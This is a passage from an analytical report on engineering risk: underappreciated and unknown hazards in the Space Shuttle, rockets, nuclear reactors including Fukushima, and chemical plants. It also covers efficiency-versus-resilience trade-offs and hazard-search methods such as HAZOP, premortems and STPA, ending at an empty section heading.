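People at NASA knew about both hazards, so neither accident came from an unknown unknown. The hardware had behaved in ways its designers had not intended, and NASA had years to stop and find out why. Budget and schedule pressure made stopping harder, though the board thought NASA's culture had as much to do with the loss of Columbia as the foam did. It also held the White House and Congress partly responsible for the constraints on NASA. Continuing to fly proved more expensive than stopping would have been. The Shuttle was out of service for 32 months after Challenger, and a White House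 committee put the cost of recovery at $12 billion.

### A forest planned for the wrong sparks

Good design can also make a system fragile. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this with a simple model of a forest on a grid, where each square either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards.

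If a forester plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until they cover about 59% of the squares. Beyond that point, most of the trees form one connected mass, and a single spark can burn nearly all of it. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle achieved yields above 90% this way on a 32-by-32 grid.

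Firebreaks use up land, so the forester puts most of them where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken patches where sparks are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the rule for the best patch size s at a place where the chance of a spark is p:

s ∝ p^(−2/3)

If sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one area, its patches should therefore be 100 times larger.

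Suppose 99.9% of sparks land in the western half of a forest. A forester might therefore divide the west into 100 small patches and leave the whole east as one. A second forester uses about the same length of firebreak to divide the entire forest into 60 equal patches.

| Average share of the forest burned by one spark | Tuned forest | Evenly divided forest |
|---|---|---|
| Sparks land where expected | 0.55% | 1.7% |
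| Sparks land equally in both halves | 25% | 1.7% |

The tuned forest loses a third as much as the evenly divided forest under expected conditions, but about fifteen times as much if the weather changes. It is also more sensitive to mistakes. A gap in the firebreak between one small western patch and the large eastern patch nearly doubles the expected loss, to about 1.05%. In the evenly divided forest, a gap between two patches adds at most about 0.1 percentage points.

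Carlson and Doyle call this combination of high performance and hidden fragility highly optimised tolerance. They think it also occurs in power grids, computer networks and living things, which cope well with common disturbances but can fail badly after a small unexpected one. They stress that their model is not a realistic picture of any of these systems and is only remotely connected with managing forests. It also doesn't match the size distribution of real fires. Newman and colleagues calculate that fires at least ten times larger should be about 32 times rarer in the model, but among real forest fires they are only about three times rarer.

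Newman and colleagues also found that much of the danger can be avoided with little loss of yield. Carlson and Doyle's forester maximises the average yield and accepts an occasional enormous fire. Newman and colleagues made the forester strongly averse to large losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, very large fires became much rarer, while the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with even stronger aversion. They expected this forest to cope better with gaps and unexpected sparks too, but did not test it. They also warned that caution could reduce the yield more in other models.

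The example of the two imaginary foresters supports the same conclusion, since dividing the forest evenly reduces the timber yield by only about one percentage point. The fragility comes from pursuing the last small gain in average output. This weakens the claim that efficiency and safety must conflict, but it also suggests that managers who cut costs to the limit may be giving up a lot of protection to save very little money.

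### Are efficient systems more fragile in practice?

In *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017) compared the two properties in the road networks of 40 US urban areas. They used public road maps and census data to estimate how many people commute between each pair of places. In their model, drivers take the quickest route, and traffic slows as a road fills up. They set the model's parameters using observed delays in 20 areas and tested it on the other 20, where its predicted delays had a correlation of 0.63 with the real ones.

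Researchers measured a city's efficiency by how few hours the average rush-hour driver loses to traffic in a normal year. To measure resilience, they simulated traffic with a random 5% of road links slowed to one kilometre an hour, let drivers choose new routes, and calculated the additional delay. They repeated this 20 times for each city.

Los Angeles and San Francisco normally have similar delays, but the disruption increased delays by 9.5% in Los Angeles and 56% in San Francisco. Traffic in Los Angeles spread onto smaller roads, whereas in San Francisco it built up on the main highways. Virginia Beach, Providence and Jacksonville normally had little congestion but became severely congested under mild disruption.

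Ganin and colleagues conclude that efficiency and resilience "are not correlated", but their own results show a moderate correlation of 0.49 (p ≈ 0.001) between a city's normal traffic delay and the additional delay when roads fail. Cities that were slower on normal days tended to lose more time when roads failed, which is the opposite of what a trade-off between efficiency and resilience would predict. Normal delay accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in additional delay between cities, so a planner could not use it to predict resilience reliably.

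The study is a limited test of the critics' argument. Ganin and colleagues checked the model's normal delays against real data, but not its predictions for disrupted roads. For those, they noted only that 2.5 centimetres of snow had gridlocked Washington, the least resilient city in their model. They suggest that investing only to reduce normal delays may increase the risk of rare, severe ones, but the study cannot show this because it compares different cities at one time and does not follow any city as it becomes more efficient.

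Boeing and Ha (2024), in *Resilient by Design*, ran a much larger simulation, covering 8,005 urban areas in 178 countries. They tested 10,000 random trips in each area and removed up to 10% of the junctions, choosing them at random, by low elevation to imitate a flood, or by importance to imitate an attack. On average, 34% of trips were still possible after the most important 10% of junctions were removed, compared with 60% after a random 10% were removed.

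Cities coped better with disruption when their junctions had more connections, they depended less on a few bottlenecks, and their streets were more direct. For example, a river divides both Toulouse and Amsterdam. When Boeing and Ha removed each city's most important junctions, fewer than 5% of trips remained possible in Amsterdam, but more than 40% did in Toulouse, where a couple of less important bridges survived.

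Direct routes and good connections also help drivers on ordinary days, so one design can improve both efficiency and resilience. However, directness had a fairly small effect, and Boeing and Ha did not model congestion or include construction costs. Much of the disagreement about efficiency comes from the choice of what to count. A city treasurer might regard a second bridge as waste even though drivers find it useful every day. Spare capacity in regular use is easier to defend in a budget than a reserve that is used only when something goes wrong.

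### The case for cutting slack

Money spent on slack could often do more good elsewhere. Suppose the chemical plant's $10 billion accident would kill 10,000 people, with each death counted as $1 million. With the unlisted risks included, the strong building would save an average of 2.5 lives a year for $2 million, or $800,000 per life. A health service that could save a life for $100,000 would save 20 with the same money. The building passes the cost-benefit test but is still a poor way to save lives. This is a serious objection to public spending on slack, but a weaker justification for a private company to cut its reserves, because the company will probably pass the savings to shareholders or customers rather than to a hospital.

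There is also no clear point at which to stop adding general protection. Bostick and colleagues want agencies to prepare better for surprises, but they point out that strengthening every part of a system against every kind of threat becomes more and more expensive. They think most infrastructure already has the cost-effective precautions, and they would accept somewhat more risk to spend more on recovery.

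Idle equipment can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a backup generator develops a hidden fault once every five years on average. If engineers test it once a year, it will be out of order about 10% of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to under 1%. A reserve therefore needs continued spending on maintenance, but an organisation that is short of money may keep the generator and cut the tests. Unused skills can also deteriorate unnoticed. Oliver and colleagues studied Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed readings briefly failed and the autopilot switched off. One of the pilots put the aircraft into a stall, and the crew could not recover. Long-haul pilots do very little flying by hand, so they have few chances to practise the skills they need when the automation stops.

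Yet the same automation has helped make flying much safer overall. It reduces pilots' workload and stops them from making dangerous manoeuvres. Most types of airline accident have become less common, but accidents in which pilots lose control have not. These killed nearly 1,400 people between 2006 and 2015. Safety engineers therefore have to weigh the many ordinary errors that automation prevents against the rare emergencies it makes harder to handle.

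Efficient operation can also help people notice and correct problems. Supporters of just-in-time production argue that large stocks hide faults, because a factory with three weeks' supply can tolerate an unreliable machine, while one with two days' supply has to repair it. Rasmussen argued that a firm following a fixed annual plan can cope only with disturbances its planners predicted, while a just-in-time firm keeps adjusting to what happens. He also thought people may work more safely close to a danger they can see than behind a large safety margin that cost pressure will erode unpredictably.

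These arguments work best for frequent problems, such as label jams, which give a factory regular chances to learn. They work less well for the problem with the cleaning fluid and the gas detectors. The saline factory had never had that problem, so running with less stock could not have taught its managers to prevent it. When it happened, they had two days' supply for a six-day stoppage.

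## How much past assessments missed, and how much of it was unknown to everyone

The strong building at the imaginary chemical plant was worth buying only if the plant's unlisted risks were more than three times as large as the listed one. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett tried to measure such a ratio in real systems by comparing predictions with later experience for the Space Shuttle, other rockets and nuclear reactors. They concluded that in a complex system with little or no operating history, the risks analysts have missed or underrated are typically about four times as large as the risks they have understood.

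A ratio of four would justify the building. But the ratio combines unknown unknowns with underappreciated risks, so it doesn't show how much of the danger a longer list of risks would have included.

### The Space Shuttle

Over 28 years, analysts produced very different estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle crew on a single flight.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew |
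|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach with more use of failure data | 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, covering part of the Shuttle | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar analysis, never published | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs after the loss of Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA analysts later used the most recent model to work out what the risk had been at each launch. They put the risk of the first flight, in 1981, at 1 in 12. The 1982 forecast was therefore between 80 and 800 times too low, although the 1983 forecast was much closer.

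To estimate how much a good assessment would have missed at the time, one of the study's researchers replaced two entries in this model, the risks from booster failure and from debris strikes, with modern values, as if neither Shuttle accident had happened. He treated the new total as the "known" risk. The full risk was about five times the known risk just before Challenger's last launch, and about three times before the 87th flight.

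Both figures are estimates. The "actual" risk comes from another PRA, which may have gaps of its own. The "known" risk is a guess, by someone who knew about both accidents, at what an analyst who had never heard of them would have calculated. The flight record doesn't show whether the risk was as high as 1 in 12. If it had been 1 in 12 throughout, the chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss on the 25th would have been 1.0%. At a fifth of that risk, 1 in 60, the chance would have been 1.1%. The case for the higher figure depends on what engineers later learned about the O-rings and the foam.

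### Rockets that fail early

Rockets fail often enough to provide better statistics. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 launch systems from 1957 to 1999. Fifteen of these systems flew at least five times, and 21 of their 75 combined first five launches failed, or 28%. Over all 3,665 launches, the 19 systems failed 251 times, or 6.8%.

For the four systems that Benjamin and colleagues examined closely, the early risk fell at about the same rate:

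p(n) = p₀ × exp(−0.018n)

Here p₀ is the initial chance of failure and n is the number of flights so far. The risk halves after about 40 flights. For the American Atlas rocket, it fell from 43% to about 21%. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the similar rates to every programme's policy of removing each fault as soon as a failure revealed it. This policy reduces risk slowly when a system seldom flies. The Shuttle took ten years to make its first 40 flights.

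The systems differed more in how much of their initial risk was unknown. Soviet engineers developed the closely related Soyuz and Molniya rockets in a great hurry, and the total risk at first was about ten times the known risk. For Atlas, it was about three times. Delta was based on an older rocket, Thor, which had failed on five of its ten launches in its first year. Delta's designers replaced the unreliable parts, so its total risk was no higher than its known risk. This supports Downer's argument that engineers can predict a design's reliability more accurately when it closely resembles an earlier design.

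The estimate of "known" risk is again the weak point. Most of these rockets had no PRA, so there was no list of expected failures to compare the actual ones with. Benjamin and colleagues in effect took the slow decline in failures late in a rocket's life, extended it back to the first launch and called the result the known risk. For Soyuz and Molniya, this gives a known risk of 7% at the first launch, out of a total of 72%. But some early failures may have come from faults that engineers had listed but not yet had time to fix. The estimates for single rockets also depend on the statistical method, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, and other methods have given both higher and lower starting rates. The records clearly show that new rockets fail more often than old ones, but not how many of the early failures were unexpected.

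### Three reactor accidents

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, with three accidents in which fuel melted: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the one in 20,000 that the Reactor Safety Study had predicted.

Benjamin and colleagues judged that only Fukushima was of a kind the study had covered. The study's estimate of the chance of losing cooling water did not allow for misleading instruments like those at Three Mile Island. Operators caused the Chernobyl accident through harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover.

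The Reactor Safety Study fixed its list of accidents in 1975, so it provides a fair basis for counting unlisted ones. Two unlisted accidents in 15,080 reactor-years give a rate of about 1 per 7,500 reactor-years, more than two and a half times the study's total rate for all the accidents it listed.

A rate based on two events is very uncertain, however. If unlisted accidents happen at random and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 62,000 to 1 in 2,100. At the lower end, unlisted accidents would be a third as frequent as the study predicted listed ones would be. The rate may also have fallen, perhaps because operators learned from the two accidents. Both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, but at a steady rate, two accidents would both happen that early about 7% of the time.

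The classification is just as open to dispute. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error were important, so an assessor could reasonably treat Three Mile Island as a listed accident whose probability was badly underestimated. That would leave one unlisted accident, and an interval from about 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 2,700 reactor-years. The comparison with the prediction is also imperfect, because the study covered American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Fuel also melted in three reactors at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five meltdowns, or one in about 3,000 reactor-years.

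### Other estimates of the gap

Benjamin and colleagues found similar gaps in records of aircraft parts and military equipment, whose early failure rates were up to 6 or 12 times their later rates. They halved these ratios to 3 and 6 to allow for improvements in technology, a correction they borrowed from the Shuttle.

Robert Bea, an engineer who has helped investigate more than 30 major failures, gives a larger figure in *Learning About Ambiguity* (2015). He writes that analyses understate the likelihood of failure by a factor of ten or more if they leave out human and organisational mistakes. He adds that they can understate long-term damage beyond the site by a factor of more than 100. He has unusual experience, but the article does not include the data behind either figure.

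Physicists have tried to estimate the effect of unknown errors from disagreements between measurements. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, compared two methods. The older one assigns every measurement some chance of being simply wrong and estimates that chance from the disagreements. In Hatfield's three examples, both methods roughly doubled the usual margin of error and made extreme results many orders of magnitude more likely, though their estimates of that likelihood typically differed by a factor of about ten. Hatfield calls the problem partly ill-defined, because any model of unknown errors may itself be wrong.

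Safety engineers seldom have several independent estimates of a risk to compare, but by 1983 the Shuttle's managers had two, and one was at least 28 times the other. Even without knowing which was right, the managers could have concluded that nobody understood the risk well.

These ratios mostly describe new designs. Predictions have matched experience much better in mature fields such as airliners, so a ratio of four is a reasonable warning only for new systems.

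### Underrated hazards and a change of foam

Benjamin and colleagues classify both Shuttle losses as underappreciated risks because people at NASA already knew about the O-rings and the foam. The Shuttle's factor of five therefore contains no unknown unknowns. It is evidence that calculations can be wrong, but we can learn little from it about whether lists of risks are incomplete.

A less famous episode comes closer to an unknown unknown. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's external tank, to comply with a federal directive. Debris then began to strike the Shuttle much more often, which raised the total risk of losing the crew by about 80%, according to the retrospective model. Engineers already knew about debris strikes, but nobody had expected the new way of applying foam to cause more of them. Like the saline factory's cleaning fluid, the change had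 a sensible purpose unrelated to the harm it caused.

Fukushima is harder to classify. Benjamin and colleagues count it as a known risk. They add that, with only one accident of its type, nobody can rule out that the estimated probability was right and the plant was unlucky. Documents from before the accident help to judge whether the estimate was right.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 struck off Japan's east coast. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station were running, and all three shut down automatically. The earthquake cut every power line to the site, so diesel generators started to run the cooling pumps. About 45 minutes later a tsunami reached the plant. It stopped all but one of the generators, flooded the batteries of two reactors and the switchgear that could have connected outside power, and destroyed the seawater pumps that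 carried heat to the ocean. Over the next three days, the fuel in all three reactors overheated and melted. The authorities evacuated more than 300,000 people.

The generators, batteries and pumps were supposed to back each other up, but they stood low enough for one tsunami to reach them all, which made this a common-cause failure. Japanese chroniclers had recorded tsunamis for centuries.

The main evidence available before 2011 appears below, as reported in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) and *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015). TEPCO is the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned the plant.

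| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 869 | A tsunami hits the coast near Sendai, north of the site, after an earthquake of about magnitude 8.6 | A catalogue of 1974 cites 19 studies of it, but the plant's designers do not allow for it |
| 1611 | Another tsunami, which the catalogue rates as equally severe | The designers do not allow for this one either |
| 1960 | An earthquake off Chile sends a 3.1-metre wave to the Fukushima coast | The designers treat this as the largest wave the plant will face |
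| 1999 | Floodwater enters the Blayais nuclear plant in France | European operators strengthen their plants; Japanese operators know of the case, but TEPCO does not do the same |
| 2004 | The Indian Ocean tsunami floods the pump house of a nuclear plant at Kalpakkam, India | Operators there shut the reactor down safely; Japanese nuclear practice does not change |
| 2008 | TEPCO's preliminary simulations suggest that it has seriously underestimated the danger | TEPCO does not follow them up, and tells the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami |

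International guidance asked operators to protect plants against events that might happen only once in 10,000 years. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* explains that this means collecting historical and prehistoric evidence, whereas Fukushima Daiichi's original design was based on a tsunami from only a few years earlier. TEPCO later raised its estimate to 6.1 metres, but the tsunami that hit the plant was about 13 metres high.

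Beyond Nuclear's *Tepco ignored 2008 warning about tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi* (2011), an anti-nuclear group's summary of a Guardian report, states that TEPCO rejected a 2008 internal study warning of a 10-metre wave. At the time, Masao Yoshida headed the department responsible for the plant. By 2011 he was the plant's manager, and he won praise for continuing to cool the reactors with seawater against TEPCO's orders.

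Other nuclear plants on the same coast provide a useful comparison. These figures are from Synolakis and Kânoğlu.

| Plant | Wave expected before 2011 | Wave in 2011 | Height of the site | Backup generators damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13 m | 14.8 m | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | 13 m | 10–13 m | 12 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | 9 m | 12 m | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | 5 m | 8 m | 1 of 3 |

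The 2011 tsunami was as high at the Onagawa nuclear plant as at Fukushima Daiichi, but Onagawa was almost undamaged. Onagawa is closer to the coast where tsunamis killed about 22,000 people in 1896 and 3,000 in 1933, so its engineers had stronger reasons to expect a high wave. Still, their estimate shows that people could prepare for such a wave without foreseeing the 2011 tsunami.

TEPCO's defenders can point to the size of the 2011 earthquake, which had a magnitude of 9.0. According to The Week's *Black swans*, Japan's largest previous earthquake measured 8.5. In 2009 an official Japanese report gave an 80–90% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.7 near the 2011 epicentre within 30 years. The 2011 earthquake released about 90 times as much energy as one of that size, so the official forecast badly underestimated how large an earthquake could occur there.

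To protect the plant from a flood, however, TEPCO did not have to predict which earthquake would cause one. Acton and Hibbs argue that the company could have moved the generators and batteries to higher ground or put them in watertight bunkers, and better protected the seawater pumps. Those measures would have helped whatever caused the flood. A sea wall would have been less certain to work. The breakwater at the town of Kamaishi, further north, took more than 30 years and nearly $1.5 billion to build, and the same tsunami largely destroyed it.

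Fukushima was therefore an underappreciated risk from the start, since the designers had listed tsunamis but planned for too small a wave. By 2008 it was also an unknown known, because TEPCO's staff had produced figures that the people in charge did not act on. Japan's parliamentary investigation blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. International House of Japan (2026) quotes a later American review that called the lack of a strong safety culture "an important contributing factor". Pielke (2011) called the disaster "a black swan of our own making", citing a Wall Street Journal report that senior engineers had known for years about the design flaw that stopped the cooling.

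### Accidents in the chemical industry

Famous disasters may not be typical, so a large set of ordinary accidents is a better test of how often hazards are unknown. In *Process Safety Incidents*, the process safety specialist Paul Baybutt (2016) analysed 68 incidents that the US Chemical Safety Board had investigated. He found an average of five recognised deficiencies per incident, and as many as 13. The most common concerned work outside normal operation, which played a part in more than 60% of cases, followed by weak safeguards, badly placed buildings and poor procedures. *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, a summary from Baybutt's consultancy, Primatech, reports that almost none of these problems became less common over time.

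Baybutt concluded that "virtually all" the incidents were preventable. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Krausmann and Necci, 2021) quotes a journal version in which he went further and called all of them predictable.

But wherever a company had carried out a formal hazard analysis, Baybutt himself found it deficient. One recurring fault was that the analysis had not identified the incident that later happened, although people elsewhere in the industry understood the hazard. These omissions support the critics' claim that assessors' lists are incomplete, but also the risk analysts' claim that more competent work would have filled many of the gaps.

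Newer incidents look much the same. Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Reports to Insights*, classified 81 chemical releases between 2020 and early 2025, which killed 14 people and did $3.5 billion of damage. They attributed 22 mainly to equipment in poor condition, 19 to human and organisational problems and 11 to faulty procedures. However, they had to choose among 18 categories of cause, none of which was for causes nobody could have known about, so an accident caused by unknown chemistry would have gone under another heading.

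The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, examined 50 incidents and found that all of them were knowable. From its wider experience, it reports a few accidents involving chemical reactions that nobody had understood, and it puts these at less than 1% of major accidents. That may be right, but the 50 incidents can't establish it. By the 3/T rule, finding no such accidents in 50 cases rules out only a share above about 6%. Baybutt's 68 cases would lower that limit to just over 4%. Both limits assume that the cases are a fair sample, and a count of incidents gives a small fire the same weight as a catastrophe.

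Baybutt and the institute also sell hazard analysis or training in it, so they have a commercial interest in showing that better analysis prevents accidents.

### Black swans and excuses

The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has a huge effect and seems explainable afterwards. The name refers to Europeans' belief that all swans were white, which they held until they found black ones in Australia. Taleb's definition depends on the observer, so the same event can be a black swan for one person and not for another.

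The risk analysts Terje Aven and Bodil Krohn divided black swans into three types, which Krausmann and Necci summarise:

- events that science knows nothing about;
- events that the assessors don't know about but other people do;
- events that the assessors have listed but dismissed because they judged the probability negligible.

In this report's terms, these are roughly unknown unknowns that nobody knew about, unknown knowns, and an extreme kind of underappreciated risk. Aven's broad definition is useful to analysts because it reminds them to re-examine scenarios that somebody has ruled out. Krausmann and Necci accept only the first type, arguing that the other two let companies describe bad management as fate. Bea does almost the opposite, reserving "black swan" for surprises that were knowable, so readers can tell little from the label alone about what people knew.

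Whether a failure was unknown to everyone can matter a great deal in deciding who must pay or change. In 2010 an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing one of the largest marine oil spills in history. The disaster cost BP more than $65 billion. Some commentators called it a black swan. According to a press report that Krausmann and Necci cite, the head of Exxon accused BP of harming the industry by suggesting that the disaster was not a black swan and had lessons for every oil company. Each company had an interest in its own version, because Exxon had no reason to change how it drilled if the blowout was a freak event, and BP looked less careless if its rivals ran the same risks.

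The law can create a similar incentive. In 2017 Hurricane Harvey flooded a Texas chemical plant and knocked out the main power and the backup generators that kept its organic peroxides cold. The chemicals caught fire, and 21 people went to hospital. The plant's insurer had warned about flooding, and the area had flooded badly in 1994 and 2015, but the company had not considered the loss of its cooling system a credible risk. When it faced prosecution, the company blamed an act of God. The storm was extreme, bringing record rainfall to the Houston area, but a flood at the plant was foreseeable.

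Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, argues that people in industry and government have used "black swan" and "perfect storm" as excuses for waiting until an accident happens. *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), a Stanford University summary of that work, reports that she considers true black swans extremely rare and gives the AIDS virus as one of very few examples. PR Newswire's *Government, Industry Can Better Manage Risks Of Very Rare Catastrophic Events* reports that she regards Deepwater Horizon as a case in which industry and regulators waited too long.

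ENTSO-E's president called the Iberian blackout a "perfect storm". Paté-Cornell reserves that phrase for rare combinations of familiar events, which she argues analysts can estimate in advance because they have seen each component and how the components affect one another. For surprises of either kind, she recommends watching for early signs and near misses, strengthening the system and planning a response. She claims only that analysts can give probabilities for scenarios, not that they can predict accidents.

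Her argument is strong for combinations somebody has already thought of, but weaker for those nobody had thought to connect, such as the cleaning fluid and the gas detectors. Primatech's *Black Swan Events and Process Safety* makes the more practical point that a team that expects to find nothing will probably stop looking too soon, which holds even if some accidents are unknowable.

### How clear the signals were at the time

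Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was easier to foresee than it was. It is a serious problem for nearly all the evidence that past hazards were knowable. The Week observes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 look entirely predictable in retrospect, and that official investigators later concluded that American officials could have "connected the dots".

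Suppose staff at the saline factory report 300 worries a year. Over ten years, one of the 3,000 reports describes a fault that later stops production. Investigators find that report and ask why the managers ignored it, but they see it as a clear warning only because they already know which fault to look for. Without that knowledge, the managers would have had to check all 3,000 reports, which at £2,000 each would have cost £6 million.

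But some warnings were credible even without hindsight. A warning is more convincing if somebody wrote it down before the accident, named the place and the harm, and gave a reason to take it more seriously than other warnings. TEPCO's 2008 simulations meet this standard because they concerned one plant and one hazard, and contradicted the figure on which the plant's safety depended. The warning from Red Eléctrica's parent company before the Iberian blackout was too vague to meet it. The best evidence that a warning was credible at the time is that other people acted on similar information without knowing the outcome, as European operators did after the flood at Blayais.

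Baybutt's five deficiencies per incident are harder to interpret because he studied only plants that had accidents. If similar plants without accidents also have five, the deficiencies may still be dangerous, but nobody could have used them to predict which plant would have the next accident. To find out, investigators would have to inspect a sample of accident-free plants as thoroughly as those that had accidents, preferably without knowing which plants were in which group.

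## Methods that search for more hazards

A more thorough search could have filled many of the gaps that Baybutt found in chemical companies' hazard analyses. Safety engineers have developed several methods for searching, in which people answer questions they would not have asked on their own.

In articles from 2014 and 2015, the management researchers Ranga Ramasesh and Tyson Browning explained why such searches can work. They distinguished unknown unknowns that nobody could have discovered beforehand from "knowable" ones, which a project team could have found with reasonable effort. The saline factory's problem was knowable, since anyone who wiped a little of the new cleaning fluid near a gas detector would have discovered it within a minute. Ramasesh and Browning also listed six factors that make knowable surprises more likely.

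| Factor | Meaning | At the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Many parts affect one another | Cleaning, fire safety and filling share one hall |
| Complicatedness | People find the system hard to understand | No single person can explain all the shutdown and restart rules |
| Dynamism | Things change quickly | The new fluid and the new detectors arrive within two months |
| Equivocality | People work from vague or ambiguous information | A memo calls the new fluid "safe for the line" |
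| Mindlessness | People rely on habit and overlook weak signals | The fire-safety team tests equipment at weekends because it always has |
| Project pathologies | The organisation keeps knowledge apart | The hygiene and fire-safety teams report to different managers |

These factors can help managers decide where to search first. But Ramasesh and Browning built their list from existing theory, so managers cannot use it to determine how many surprises remain. Mindlessness is also much easier to diagnose after an accident than before one.

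### Prompts, premortems and near misses

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant's drawings one pipe or vessel at a time. For each one, it combines a quantity such as flow, temperature or composition with a guide word such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" or "as well as". For the pipe that brings water to the factory's mixing tank, "reverse flow" prompts the team to ask what could push salt solution back into the water supply. Few engineers would think of this unprompted, because the pipe is meant to carry water into the tank.

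With seven guide words, five quantities and 40 pipes, the team has 1,400 questions. At five minutes each, they would take about 117 hours, although the team can skip meaningless ones such as "reverse temperature". The guide words also work only on things the team has decided to study. Applying "as well as" to the air in the filling hall would make people ask which other vapours a gas detector might meet, but a team working from drawings of pipes might never consider the air.

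Analysts can also take their prompts from research on past accidents. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, reviewed more than 30 safety topics and sorted the causes they found into six groups: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. An analyst picks two things, such as an engineer and a repair job, and asks whether any listed cause, such as complacency or lack of expertise, could make one endanger the other. Leong and colleagues showed that this checklist fits into existing methods, but they did not compare analysts who used it with analysts who didn't. They also warned against relying on it too heavily, because no checklist contains every cause.

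Their paper opens with an imaginary meeting before a flight trial. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too many tasks at once, but isn't sure it matters and keeps quiet. A premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, is meant to help such people speak. Before a project starts, its leader asks everyone to imagine that it has failed badly and to write down why. People often find it easier to explain a failure than to predict one, and a doubt sounds less disloyal when the leader has asked for it. The factory's night-shift fitter might have mentioned the blocked roof drain in a premortem. The technique mainly brings out unknown knowns, so it depends on who is in the room, and a meeting without any cleaners would probably not have discussed the cleaning fluid.

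Near-miss reporting starts from events that have already happened, so it does not depend on imagining them. An employee reports an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and analysts work out what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a near miss 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Sharing reports reveals rare problems much sooner. If a detector fault occurs once a century at each factory, a single factory will probably go decades without it, but a group of 500 will have about five cases a year. NASA has run a shared system for American aviation since 1976, collecting confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The regulator usually does not punish people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar system for gas detectors might have warned the saline factory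 if the technician who saw the same fluid trip a detector in a dairy had reported it.

Staff still have to read the reports and interpret them correctly, as NASA's managers failed to do with the foam strikes on the Shuttle.

### A controller, a valve and a sensor

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe commands rather than broken parts. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) sets out its four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls each part of the system, including operators, managers and machines. Next, they examine each command and ask when it could be unsafe. Finally, they ask why a person or machine might give that unsafe command, or why a correct command might not take effect.

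In the third step, analysts consider four possibilities: the controller does not give a command that the system needs, gives a command that causes harm, gives a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops a command too soon or continues it too long. They must also specify the circumstances, because the same command can be safe in some and unsafe in others. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives the example of an operator who opens a train's doors while the train is moving, rather than at a platform, where opening them is safe.

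Suppose the saline factory's gas detector sends its readings to a controller, which can close a valve on the hall's gas pipe. The filling line stops when the gas is off. The managers want to prevent both an explosion and a shortage of saline.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a traditional method, analysts start with the parts and work out how each could fail. The detector could go dead or read too high, the valve could stick, and the controller could lose power. Analysts using STPA can find these faults too, but they also find the following cases, in which every part works as its maker intended.

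| Type of unsafe command | What the controller does | How it can happen without a broken part |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Leaves the valve open during a leak | A fan blows the gas away from the detector |
| Given wrongly | Closes the valve when there is no leak | The detector reacts to another vapour |
| Given too late | Closes the valve after gas has filled the hall | Designers made the controller wait for several high readings, to avoid false alarms |
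| Stopped too soon | Reopens the valve while the pipe is still leaking | Closing the valve cleared the gas, so the readings returned to normal |

In the last case, the valve would keep opening and closing, and more gas would escape each time. The designers could prevent this by requiring someone to inspect the pipe before the valve reopens. Analysts can turn each of the other rows into a similar requirement.

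The second row describes what stopped the factory. An FMEA might list "detector reads too high", but engineers would probably treat this as a defect and buy a better detector, which would react to the cleaning fluid just as strongly. With STPA, they have to ask what else in the hall could look like a gas leak. That is a much better question, but it reveals this hazard only if someone thinks of the cleaners.

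### Trials of the methods

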